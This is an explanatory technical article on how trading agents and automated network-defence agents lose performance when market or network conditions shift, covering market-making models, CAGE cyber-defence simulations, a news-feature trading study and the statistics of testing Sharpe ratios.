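# Robustness of trading and cybersecurity agents to uncertain and changing environments

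## What these agents do and what can change around them

A trading agent is a program that places orders in a financial market. A network-security agent is a program that defends a computer network against intruders or, in tests, attacks one. Both make long series of decisions with little or no human approval, and both rely on assumptions about their environment, such as how far prices swing in a day, how often other traders send orders, how many machines are on the network, and how many of its alerts are false. An agent is robust if it still performs acceptably when such assumptions fail. The assumptions may be wrong from the first day of use because training conditions differed from those in practice, which researchers call distribution shift. They may also fail later because the market or network changes, which is called non-stationarity.

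Designers build these agents in two main ways. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward over time. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a broker's order interface or a command line. Much of the automation in trading and cybersecurity uses neither method and follows rules that people wrote.

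### Two tasks

A market maker continuously quotes a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a higher one at which it will sell (the ask), and it earns the difference when both orders trade. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) gives an example in which the best prices on offer are 100.00 to buy and 100.50 to sell, so the mid-price is 100.25. The market maker bids 99.50 and asks 101.00, for 100 units each. If both orders trade, it makes 1.50 × 100 = 150. But suppose only the bid trades and the mid-price then drops to 98.50. The market maker now holds 100 units that cost 99.50 apiece and are worth 98.50, a loss of 100. The risk of such a loss is called inventory risk. A market maker can reduce it by trading out of the position at a cost or, as *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) notes, by shifting its quotes to attract trades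 in the other direction.

Spooner and Savani's agent could choose one of nine pairs of quotes at various distances from the mid-price, or place an order that cut its inventory at once. It observed its own inventory and quotes, along with market measures such as volatility and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Using profit and loss as the reward often made learning unstable. Their preferred reward subtracts part of any profit from favorable price moves on held inventory but counts losses in full, so the agent has less reason to speculate.

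*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the defender's task in CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition in simulated network defence. At each time step the agent receives two flags for every machine (host), one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. Some alerts are false, and some intrusions trigger no alert. The agent can examine a host more closely, which takes two steps, or try to delete the intruder's processes, which takes three. It can also restore the host to a known good state, which takes five steps and disrupts service, or cut off traffic to a whole zone of the network. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that each response has a downside whether or not an intruder was there. An intruder can spread while the defender waits for certainty, but restoring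 every flagged host locks out the people the defender works for.

### The decision process

Researchers write both tasks in the same notation. The environment is everything outside the agent; for a defender, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, count the hosts, the ordinary users and the attacker as parts of it. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s' with probability

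P(s'|s,a; θ)

and returns a reward r. The symbol θ stands for the environment's parameters, e.g. the volatility of a share or the number of hosts in a subnet. Together with the sets of states and actions and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, this makes a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

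G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Hicks and colleagues give typical rewards for a defender: −2 when an intruder takes a host, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. With these values, restoring a host increases the total reward if it prevents a single compromise, but restoring one on a false alarm cancels the reward from ten steps of leaving the network alone.

Neither agent sees the whole state. The market maker cannot observe what other traders intend, and the defender cannot directly observe which hosts the intruder controls. The partially observed form of the process therefore adds a set of possible observations and a rule O(o|s,a) for the probability of each. A single observation does not contain everything relevant, so a good policy usually needs some memory of earlier ones.

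### Five kinds of uncertainty

A policy trained for one value of θ may do badly at another. How badly it does and what would help both depend on how the difference arises.

In the first case, θ is fixed but unknown. A market maker that starts quoting an unfamiliar share does not know how quickly orders at a given distance from the mid-price will trade. A defender may not know the size of its network. CAGE Challenge 4, for example, draws one to six servers and three to ten user machines for each subnet at the start of every episode. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the organisers named failure to adapt to this variation as the main weakness of the other multi-agent learning entries. A fixed θ is still fairly easy to handle. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which formalised this kind of problem, treats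 θ as a hidden state that never changes, which simplifies inference considerably. Old evidence stays valid, so an agent can keep refining its estimate, or it can train beforehand on a range of values.

When θ drifts or jumps, older evidence becomes a less reliable guide to the current environment. In markets, volatility may double after an interest-rate surprise and stay high for months. Traders call a period of roughly steady statistical behaviour a regime. On a network, machines join and leave. Dudman and Bull note that the usual neural-network defender has inputs and outputs sized to the network it was trained on, so it cannot handle a new host without being redesigned and retrained. Where the policy can still run, the agent has to give older data less weight. Discounting older data faster helps the agent respond sooner to changes but makes its estimates noisier. An average over the last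 100 days takes 50 days to reflect half of a jump, while a five-day average can shift substantially because of noise alone.

In other settings, θ responds to what the agent does. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, include simulated traders who react to an imbalance between buy and sell volume in the order book. A market maker that posts a large buy order adds to that imbalance and so changes the behaviour of the traders it aims to profit from. Similarly, a network defender that repeatedly blocks a file server may push staff onto other services, which changes what "normal" traffic looks like. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) models this with a second transition rule for the hidden parameter, which takes the agents' actions as inputs. Recorded data are a poor guide to these effects because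 they don't respond to the agent. Spooner and Savani's simulator, for example, replayed the order books of ten securities from 2010, so the agent's orders could not move the market. They argued that the orders were too small to matter, which is plausible for their agent but would not be for a much larger one.

An opponent who chooses θ is more dangerous than an environment that changes without regard to the agent, because the opponent can look for the cases where the agent does badly, and good average performance doesn't protect against that. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes a market-making study in which an adversary displaces the agent's quotes. In network defense, Rice and colleagues changed the probabilities with which the scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 picks its moves. Among other changes, they raised from 0.50 to 0.80 its chance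 of trying to exploit a host it had just scanned, and made it return more often to hosts it already controlled. The average score of KEEP, a published learned defender, fell from −187.32 to −1115.65 over episodes of 500 steps. This attacker was still a fixed θ, since Rice and colleagues wrote it by hand and did not search for KEEP's weak points. A real attacker can search for them, so the natural goal for the defender is to perform well under the worst θ it might plausibly face.

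Finally, the observations may get noisier while θ stays the same. For example, a market data feed may start to lag, or a new detection rule may flood the defender with false alarms. Suppose that an intruder holds one host in sixteen and that the sensor flags a compromised host 80% of the time. If it also flags 1% of clean hosts, a flagged host has an 84% chance of being compromised. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, that chance falls to 21%, and restoring every flagged host becomes wasteful even though the intruder has not changed. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, has a module for disturbing observations that is separate from changes in the environment's dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for the same purpose, also separates noise that it redraws at every step from a bias that lasts a whole episode. This distinction matters because averaging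 over several readings removes much of the noise but none of the bias.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) states that the right mathematical model and optimisation method depend on whether the disturbance affects observations, actions, dynamics or rewards. An agent may not know which of these has changed. If alerts double, the cause could be a bigger network, a new attacker or a worse sensor, and each may need a different response. Treating the higher alert rate as normal works well if the sensor is at fault, but is a serious mistake if there is a real attacker.

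### Keeping score

Trading studies mostly report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. An account that gains 6% in each of six months of a year and loses 4% in each of the other six has an average monthly return of 1% and a standard deviation of 5%. With a risk-free rate of 0.25% a month, the monthly ratio is (1 − 0.25)/5 = 0.15, and multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.52.

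Drawdown is the fall in the account's value from its highest point so far. If the good and bad months alternate, the account is never more than 4% below its peak. If the six bad months come in a row, it falls by 21.7%. The Sharpe ratio is 0.52 and the final balance is the same in both cases, because neither depends on the order of the months. The order matters for robustness because a change of regime tends to bunch losses together, and a leveraged trader may not survive until the good months.

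Defender agents have no such shared measure of performance. Their scores are sums of penalties set by each simulator's designers, usually with zero as the best possible result. Scores from different simulators therefore can't be compared.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Much of the evidence on learned defenders comes from one piece of software, *CybORG*, which Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) built at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It includes a simulator that models a network as a set of states and actions, and an emulator that runs the same scenario on virtual machines with real security tools. In their first test, they trained 21 attacker agents in simulation and ran each ten times in the emulator, where 139 of the 210 runs succeeded (66%). Almost half of the agents succeeded every time and four never did. In one failed run, the agent omitted a routing step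 it needed to get around a firewall, probably because it had learned to rely on a quirk of the simulator's observations.

The CAGE challenges are public competitions on CybORG. The first two asked for a single agent to defend a small company network and the third for a team to defend a group of drones. The fourth, which Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, present as a test of multi-agent learning, has five defenders on a larger network. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes its other inhabitants: simulated users who now and then fall for a phishing message, and mission phases that change which zones may communicate. For the second challenge, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the reward at each step as

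R = −0.1(hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

where "hosts" and "servers" count the machines under the attacker's full control, "restore" is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker disrupted the main operational server. One disruption thus costs as much as ten restores. The defender chose among 145 actions against scripted attackers, one of which knew the network's layout in advance while another had to explore it. *CybORG++* (2024) later reported bugs in this version, including defensive actions that did not work as intended, so older scores deserve some caution.

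### How far such agents are in use

Automated trading by fixed rules is long established and happens on a very large scale. On India's National Stock Exchange, algorithms accounted for half of cash-market turnover in the 2025 financial year, up from 17% in 2011, according to exchange data in Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*. Such figures count every kind of algorithm, including programs that only split large orders into small ones, so they provide little information about learned policies. The equivalent for security teams is the playbook, a script that isolates or re-images a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. Rice and colleagues note that playbooks already run without a person in the loop.

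As of November 2026, almost no learned cyber defenders are in production. Rice and colleagues know of none whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the evidence in favour of learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds. The published record is a weaker guide to which trading agents are in use, because firms have good reason to keep profitable policies secret. Cheridito and Weiss tested their market maker in three simulated markets.

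Language-model agents have spread faster, though mostly in work that stops short of placing trades. *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) found agentic features becoming commonplace in the workflow tools of capital markets. Republic World describes Man Group, an investment firm, using a team of agents to propose and test trading ideas, while people generally still decide how much money a strategy gets. *Agents of Change, Indeed* cites a figure from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that 52% of finance firms are experimenting with agentic AI, which could include testing an assistant that summarises filings. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* reports that in April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the financial system had not yet adopted such AI in a way that posed systemic risk, though it expected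 the risks to grow.

The main exception in the same commentary is Polymarket, a market for bets on future events, where AI agents reportedly operate more than 30% of wallets. That figure is a share of accounts, which may be tiny, and it doesn't show how many of them run on language models. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes agentic tools in brokerage as moving towards placing orders and rebalancing portfolios with minimal confirmation from the client. Professional traders remain doubtful. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published in late November, they say their jobs are safe for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

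## How performance falls when conditions change

Market making has a standard model that is simple enough to work by hand. *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) derives the quotes a market maker should post if it knows how prices move and how other traders' orders arrive. Each assumption appears in the formulas as a parameter, so one can change its value and calculate what the market maker gets wrong when the assumption fails.

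### A market maker with the wrong volatility

In the model, the mid-price s follows a random walk with no trend and a constant volatility σ. Other traders' orders reach a quote at distance δ from the mid-price at a rate of

A e^(−kδ)

per unit of time. A distant quote therefore trades less often, and k sets how steeply the rate falls. The market maker wants high final wealth but is averse to risk, to a degree γ: it maximises the expected value of −e^(−γ × final wealth). Under that objective, holding q units until the close at time T is worth their market value minus a charge of

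γq²σ²(T−t)/2

The charge grows with the square of q, so each further unit is less welcome than the one before. From it follows the reservation price, which lies midway between the price at which the market maker would be indifferent to buying one more unit and the price at which it would be indifferent to selling one:

r = s − qγσ²(T−t)

A market maker with stock on its hands has a reservation price below the mid-price, and it centres its quotes there to attract buyers. The total spread between its bid and its ask is

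γσ²(T−t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where the first term pays for inventory risk and the second depends on how quickly trade falls off with distance. Both formulas are approximations, obtained by expanding the exact solution in powers of q, so they are less trustworthy for large inventories.

In the Avellaneda–Stoikov market-making model, suppose the mid-price is s = 100, inventory is q = 5, risk aversion is γ = 0.1, the order-arrival decay rate is k = 1.5 and the time remaining is T−t = 1. With volatility σ = 2, the reservation price is 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 98 and the spread is 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69. If volatility doubles to σ = 4, the reservation price falls to 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 16 = 92 and the spread widens to 1.60 + 1.29 = 2.89.

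| | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | 98.00 | 92.00 |
| Total spread | 1.69 | 2.89 |
| Bid | 97.15 | 90.55 |
| Ask | 98.85 | 93.45 |
| Charge for holding five units | 5 | 20 |

An agent that still uses σ = 2 after volatility has doubled posts the quotes in the first column when it should post those in the second. Its spread is 1.20 too narrow, so it earns too little on each pair of trades for the risk it takes. It makes a larger error with its inventory, marking its units down by 2 when it should mark them down by 8, because σ enters as a square. It calculates that the value of its holding has a standard deviation of 10 over the remaining period, but the true figure is 20. It also keeps buying. With A = 140, the value Avellaneda and Stoikov used in their simulation, a bid at 97.15 attracts sellers at a rate of about two per period, whereas a bid at 90.55 would almost never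 trade.

In a real order book, an ask below the mid-price, like those in the table, would normally trade at once against the best bid. With five units in hand, both versions of the agent would therefore start selling immediately, but they would stop at different points. With one unit left, the agent that uses σ = 2 asks 100.45 and waits for a buyer, while the one that uses σ = 4 asks 99.85 and sells straight away. The misinformed agent, which uses σ = 2, therefore keeps one or two units that it should be selling.

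This mistake need not reduce average profit. The model's prices have no trend, so extra inventory gains as often as it loses, and profit varies more. Avellaneda and Stoikov compared their strategy with one that ignored inventory in 1,000 simulations. The strategy that ignored inventory had both a higher average return and a higher standard deviation. An agent could therefore use an outdated σ for some time without its average profit revealing the problem.

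A wrong k can harm the agent in a different way, by losing it business without changing its risk much. Suppose the agent holds no inventory and uses k = 1.5, but other traders have become less willing to trade at a distance and the true value is 3. The agent then quotes a spread of 1.69 when the correct spread is 1.06. It makes more on each trade but gets only about 40% as many trades as it would at the correct spread, so it collects roughly 38% less from the spread.

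The formulas also assume that buyers and sellers arrive equally often. Moret and Lillo (2026) simulated an order book in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* and found that an extension of the model lost money once the share of buy orders moved about 0.08 away from one half. They also found that a learned agent repeatedly hit its inventory limits when order flow stayed one-sided.

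Competition can also change, though no parameter of the basic model represents it directly. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) trained four market makers in a simulated market, one each with zero, one, five and seven learned rivals. Each then traded without further training while the number of rivals changed seven times. The policy trained without rivals earned a mean reward of 3240, about 38% less than the 5254 earned by a benchmark that always used the best of the four policies for the current number of rivals. This benchmark is unattainable in practice because it requires knowing immediately when a rival has entered or left.

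The market maker trained in the toughest market, against seven rivals, did worst, with a mean reward of 1531. Fernández Vicente attributes this to the market being too hostile for the agent to learn a sensible policy.

### News features in a tariff shock

The formulas above have a handful of parameters with known meanings. A learned trading agent may take in dozens of inputs and pick up whatever relation they had to profits during training, so it can be wrong in many more ways. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) tested what happens to such relations in a market shock.

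In Yang's system, a language model (Qwen3) reads each day's news and regulatory filings about a company and turns them into four numbers: how bullish the news is, how much it matters, how far the sources conflict, and how new the story is. A separate agent uses these numbers to trade 20 large American shares and an index fund. Yang trained it by reinforcement learning on data from 2023 and 2024 and compared four versions. One received only prices and technical indicators, and the others also received the news features, a set of macroeconomic features, or both. The macroeconomic set included the VIX (an index of expected stock-market volatility), the ten-year Treasury yield and the extra interest that risky companies pay. All three versions with added features, including the "macro only" one, also received two flags for the state of the market, which the language model inferred.

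The first half of 2025 included a tariff shock, and the second half was calmer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio, and the mean maximum drawdown, across five training runs with different random seeds.

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, Jan–Jun | Sharpe ratio, Jul–Dec | Drawdown, Jan–Jun | Drawdown, Jul–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.010 ± 0.618 | 0.809 ± 0.333 | 34.9% | 15.0% |
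| Prices and news | −0.411 ± 0.690 | 1.001 ± 0.853 | 42.1% | 16.3% |
| Prices and macro | −0.007 ± 0.355 | 1.099 ± 0.695 | 34.8% | 15.3% |
| Prices, news and macro | −0.267 ± 0.284 | 1.038 ± 0.424 | 38.7% | 17.3% |
| Index fund, held throughout | – | 1.756 | – | 5.1% |

Yang attributes the results in the table to a change in which news moves share prices. In a shock, shares move together on political news, so features based on company news hurt the agent's performance. When the market calms down, company news matters again and the same features help. This explanation is sensible, and the averages are consistent with it.

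The statistics give this account little support. None of the three enriched agents differed significantly from the price-only agent in the first half (p > 0.1 for each). In the second half, the test of the agent with all inputs gave p = 0.49. The largest gap in the table between an enriched agent and the price-only agent, 0.42 in the first half, is about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent. Yang acknowledges that five seeds would miss a true difference of 0.3 more often than not. The variation between seeds also reflects only randomness in training, because all five runs traded through the same six months. A Sharpe ratio from half a year of returns has a standard error of about 1.4 from random market variation alone. The study covered only one shock, and the agents could easily rank differently in the next one.

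Yang also describes the macroeconomic inputs as a brake that lets the agent reduce its exposure when conditions worsen. But in the first half of 2025, when such a brake should have helped, the agent with these inputs had almost exactly the same Sharpe ratio and drawdown as the one without them. The supporting evidence is that the inputs carried 58% of the weight in a decision-tree model of returns. That model was separate from the trading agent, so its weights don't show how the agent used the inputs.

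The index fund outperformed every agent after adjusting for risk, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.756, well above any of theirs. The three enriched agents had higher average returns, at 13.0% to 16.0% against the fund's 11.9%, but their drawdowns were about three times as deep, so the fund was the better investment for most purposes. Yang's results for the first half include no index fund, so it is unclear how much of the agents' poor performance was due to the market.

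The more serious problem is with the word "valid" in the title. Yang tried six versions of the language model's prompt and kept the one whose outputs best predicted which shares would do well over the next five days. Each version was scored by its information ratio, which is the average daily rank correlation between prediction and return, divided by the standard deviation of that daily correlation. On data from January 2025, the winning prompt scored +0.104 and the original scored −0.024. In February, the winning prompt scored −0.044. January lies inside the first test period, so the agents with news features went into the shock with a prompt selected on part of it. Yang fairly labels that half of the test data "validation" and keeps only the second half as a locked test.

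The January result may have been chance rather than a signal that later stopped working. Multiplying an information ratio by the square root of the number of days gives a t-statistic, and values below about 2 are hard to tell from chance. January had about twenty trading days, so +0.104 corresponds to a t-statistic of less than 0.5, and it was the best of six attempts. The drop in February is equally compatible with noise. The features look somewhat better over 117 days from 2023 and 2024. The t-statistic was 2.52 for the measure of conflicting sources and 1.91 for the measure of importance, but only 1.00 for the sentiment score, the most obvious of the four features. One or two features may have carried a faint signal that the tariff shock removed, but the results are also consistent with a signal too faint to have helped in any market.

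A further check on trading costs adds little. Yang repeated the first half with a single seed and costs from zero to 0.5%, and the price-only agent beat the agent with all inputs at every cost level. At the standard cost, the agent with all inputs had a Sharpe ratio of 0.674. The main table gives this agent a mean of −0.267 and a standard deviation of 0.284 over five runs, and no single run could be that far from the mean. The cost test must therefore have used different runs or settings from the main table.

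### Defenders that meet an unfamiliar attacker

In security work, the opponent is the part of the environment most likely to change, yet researchers have often treated it as fixed. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (a "systematisation of knowledge", the field's name for a critical review), checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security for eleven methodological faults, including ignoring non-stationarity. Non-stationarity was present but unaddressed in 23 papers (35%) and partly addressed in another 13. In the remaining 30, it was either handled or did not arise. The most common error was to assume that other actors, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour.

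Two reviewers judged each paper and resolved ambiguous cases in the paper's favour, so the count of 23 is, if anything, too low. The sample also leans towards good work, since each paper had to appear at a leading venue or gather more than ten citations a year. However, the 35% is a figure for learned security tools in general, because only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence. The rest cover related tasks such as intrusion detection, penetration testing and disguising malware, and the review left out multi-agent systems like those in the fourth CAGE challenge.

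Every paper had at least two of the eleven faults, and the average was 5.8. Several of the other faults also make a loss of robustness harder to see. Thirty-eight papers showed no sign that training had been repeated with different seeds, so a reader can't tell a weak method from an unlucky run. Twenty-eight didn't show that training had run long enough for the policy to settle. Twelve used environments that McFadden and colleagues considered contrived or far too simple, and another 15 made only some effort at realism. Twenty papers didn't address partial observability, and 20 more addressed it only partly.

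McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE to show how training against a fixed opponent hurts performance. MiniCAGE is a simulator from the CybORG++ project that reproduces the second CAGE challenge with 13 hosts. It has two scripted attackers. B-line heads straight for the critical server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way there. In the scores below, zero is again the best possible value, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

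| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| A mix | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained on B-line scored −19.0 against it but −104.1 against Meander. That 85-point drop is about as large as the penalty for eight or nine disruptions of the main server. Meander is the harder opponent, and even a defender trained only on Meander scored −61.0 against it. About half of the drop (42 points) therefore comes from facing a tougher attacker, and the rest (43 points) comes from having trained on a different one.

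The defender trained against Meander coped better with a change, its score falling only from −61.0 to −79.0. This is probably because Meander moves through the whole network, so training against it exposes the defender to attacks on far more of the network than training against an intruder that always takes the shortest path.

A defender trained on a mix of both attackers did better against each one than the specialist that had not seen it, scoring −40.2 rather than −79.0 against B-line and −79.2 rather than −104.1 against Meander. But it did worse against each attacker than the specialist trained on that attacker, and its penalties against B-line were twice as large as the B-line specialist's. McFadden and colleagues conclude that the mixed defender beats both specialists on the mixed test, but its lead over the B-line specialist there is 1.2 points, with intervals more than ten points wide,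 so the result is no evidence of a lead.

Whether mixed training is worthwhile depends on how often each attacker appears. By average score, the mixed defender is the best of the three when B-line makes up roughly 32% to 54% of attacks. The B-line specialist does better above that range, and the Meander specialist does better below it. The mixed defender and the Meander specialist have nearly the same worst score (−79.2 and −79.0), so someone who cares only about the worst case has no reason to prefer the mixed defender.

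The two attackers' scripts differ in their whole plan of attack, but a much smaller change can also defeat a defender. The KEEP defender's performance collapsed when Rice and colleagues changed the probabilities within a single attacker script.

### A change in who moves first

In each step of the simulator, the defender acts before the attacker, which few people would list as an assumption. McFadden and colleagues also varied this order. They trained defenders under the original order, the reverse order and a random mix, and tested each defender under all three.

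| Trained with | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The whole drop comes from the mismatch between training and testing, not from the new order being harder, because a defender trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 in that order.

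The simulator's rules may explain these failures. Both sides choose their actions based on the same state, and the simulator then carries them out in order. If the attacker goes first, the defender's response comes one move late. One of the defender's lower-penalty actions, removing the intruder's access, works only until the intruder has gained full privileges on the host. After that, the defender has to restore the machine, which carries a one-point penalty. A defender that has always moved first can learn to rely on removing access in time, and under the other order it would keep trying this on hosts where it no longer works. McFadden and colleagues don't trace the failures in this detail, so this is a guess, but it fits the lopsided results, since a defender used to acting late loses little when it acts early.

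Varied training worked less well for turn order than it had for attackers. On the test with random order, the defender trained with the attacker always first, the less forgiving order, scored better (−18.3) than the one trained on random order (−24.6). The confidence intervals do not overlap.

Another experiment in the review changes the target instead of the opponent. SQIRL is a learned tool for finding SQL injection flaws, which are places where a website passes typed text into its database commands. Some sites first sanitise the text by stripping out dangerous characters. When McFadden and colleagues trained SQIRL only on sites without sanitisation, it found 88.7% of the flaws on similar sites and 29.8% on sites with sanitisation. Training on both kinds of site raised the second figure to 41.1% and left the first almost unchanged at 88.5%. As with Meander, most of the original drop reflects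 a harder task. The broader training recovered only about 11 of the 59 percentage points lost, and the confidence intervals for the 29.8% and 41.1% results overlap slightly.

### How soon the failure shows

How long a failure can go unnoticed depends largely on its mechanism. Wrong parameters are the easiest to detect. The misinformed market maker uses a sound rule with an outdated estimate of volatility, σ, and each price change helps correct that estimate. If price moves follow the model, an estimate of σ from n moves has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 10% after fifty moves. A doubling of volatility is obvious long before that. The number of active rivals is harder to estimate because a market maker sees the orders but not who sent them.

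A vanished correlation can take far longer to notice. At an information ratio of 0.104, the score of Yang's best prompt, the t-statistic takes about 355 trading days, or nearly a year and a half, to reach 1.96. The market may change regime several times in that period. An operator checking such a signal for signs of failure will mostly see noise. Losses would probably appear first, but they would also be ambiguous, because a weak signal has long losing runs even when it is working.

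A defender that has memorised one opponent gets evidence of how it handles another only when that other attacks, and by then the intruder is taking over hosts. A defender trained on B-line can do excellently for months without learning how it would fare against Meander, because no intruder of that kind has attacked. Its record is accurate but covers only one opponent. Because attackers can look for such gaps, past attack frequencies are a poor basis for deciding which specialist to deploy.

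Hidden timing assumptions are different because nobody wrote them down. Designers would not normally include the order of moves in θ, and varying the number of hosts or the rate of false alarms would never have exposed the dependence on it. The attacker agent that skipped a routing step in the first CybORG tests, after training on the simulator's observations, probably had a similar dependence. These faults are easy to find once somebody thinks to look, since reversing two steps in a simulator takes little work. Otherwise, they go unnoticed until deployment. A real network has no turns, and a defender may act slightly before the attacker at one point in an incident and slightly after it at another. In the simulator, randomizing the order of moves lowered the score of the defender that had always moved first from −17.2 to −45.5.

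## How robustness is tested and how the tests mislead

A test measures robustness only if it includes conditions that were absent from training. Testing an agent on its training problem is reasonable for chess, whose rules stay the same, but it can't show how the agent would perform in a new market or network. Yet Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complained in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that academic studies of investment strategies almost always report performance on the data used to design the strategy. In security, the B-line specialist scored −19.0 against B-line but −104.1 against Meander, a difference that testing against B-line alone would not have shown.

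### What to hold back

The standard procedure for trading agents is walk-forward testing. The researcher trains the agent on one stretch of history, tests it on the stretch that follows, then moves both windows forward and repeats. An agent might train on 2015 to 2019 and trade through 2020, then retrain on 2016 to 2020 and trade through 2021. Together, the test years form a record in which every decision used only earlier data. Picking test days at random would lose this separation, because most would fall between two training days with similar volatility and news.

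However, market conditions in a later test period may be similar to those in the training period. If markets were calm throughout 2015 to 2021, the two test years would provide evidence only about calm markets. A robustness test therefore also needs separate results for each market regime, and a regime that occurred once in the data counts as roughly one observation, however many days it lasted. Walk-forward results also include the benefit of regular retraining. To measure how a fixed policy's performance changes over time, researchers have to test it on later data without retraining it.

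For security agents, the equivalent is zero-shot testing, which puts the agent in an unfamiliar environment with no further training. The researcher can hold back networks, attackers or levels of alert noise from training. It helps to change one at a time, because a defender that handles a new network layout may still fail against a new attacker. How far the test departs from training also matters. CAGE Challenge 4 draws three to ten user machines for each subnet, so a newly drawn subnet of seven is well within the range the agent trained on, while a subnet of thirty would be a much harder test.

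Held-out data also become a less reliable test with reuse. Each time a researcher changes the design in response to the test score, the test period becomes a little more like training data.

### The error in a Sharpe ratio

Even a clean test may be too short to show anything. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the formula that Bailey and colleagues use gives an annualised Sharpe ratio SR a standard error of

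√((1 + SR²/2q)/y)

where q is the number of returns per year and y the number of years. With daily returns and a modest ratio, the SR² term hardly matters and the error is close to 1/√y. One year of data gives an error of 1, and four years give 0.5. A strategy whose measured ratio is 1 therefore needs nearly four years of results before that ratio is 1.96 standard errors above zero.

A live trial of a trading agent might plausibly last 50 trading days, or about ten weeks. That is 0.198 of a year, so the standard error of the annualized Sharpe ratio is 1/√0.198, or about 2.2. If the agent achieves a Sharpe ratio of 3, which looks excellent, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4. By contrast, *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a ratio of 0.64 for the stock market with a standard error of 0.10, a precision that takes about a century of data.

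The simple rule is too optimistic for strategies that make small gains most of the time and occasionally lose a great deal, as sellers of insurance do. For these, the same source gives the standard error of a single-period ratio ζ as

√((1 − skewness × ζ + (excess kurtosis + 2)/4 × ζ²)/n)

where n is the number of periods, skewness is negative when the large moves are mostly losses, and excess kurtosis measures how much more common extreme returns are than under a normal distribution. Take monthly returns with an annual ratio of 1 (so ζ = 0.29), a skewness of −2 and an excess kurtosis of 10. The error is then about 35% larger than 1/√y. Volatile days also tend to follow volatile days, which breaks the assumption of independence. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive an error formula for that case.

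Short tests are equally poor at showing that a strategy has failed. Sinclair (2025), in *Why You Can't Tell if Your Strategy "Stopped Working" (Statistically Speaking)*, simulated five years of a strategy with an expected return of 10% a year and a volatility of 20%, then set the expected return to zero for one month. In 7.5% of 3,000 repetitions, the month without an edge beat more than 90% of the earlier months. A month with the edge intact would do so about 10% of the time, so one month's return is almost no help in telling whether the edge is gone. Detecting the loss reliably would take far longer than the several months of poor returns that Sinclair suggests would be enough. The average return over y years has a standard error of 20%/√y, so a ten-point drop takes about fifteen years to reach 1.96 standard errors.

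### The best of many attempts

The errors above apply to a single strategy chosen in advance. Researchers usually try many and report the best, and the best of many noisy results is high even if every strategy is worthless. Bailey and colleagues give the expected Sharpe ratio of the winner among N independent strategies, all with a true ratio of zero, as approximately

(1/√y) × (0.423 Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + 0.577 Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)])

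where Z⁻¹[p] is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is 2.718. For 100 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.33 and 2.68, and the second bracket comes to 2.53. Dividing by √5 for five years of data gives 1.13. A search through 100 worthless strategies thus typically ends with one that appears to have a respectable Sharpe ratio over five years.

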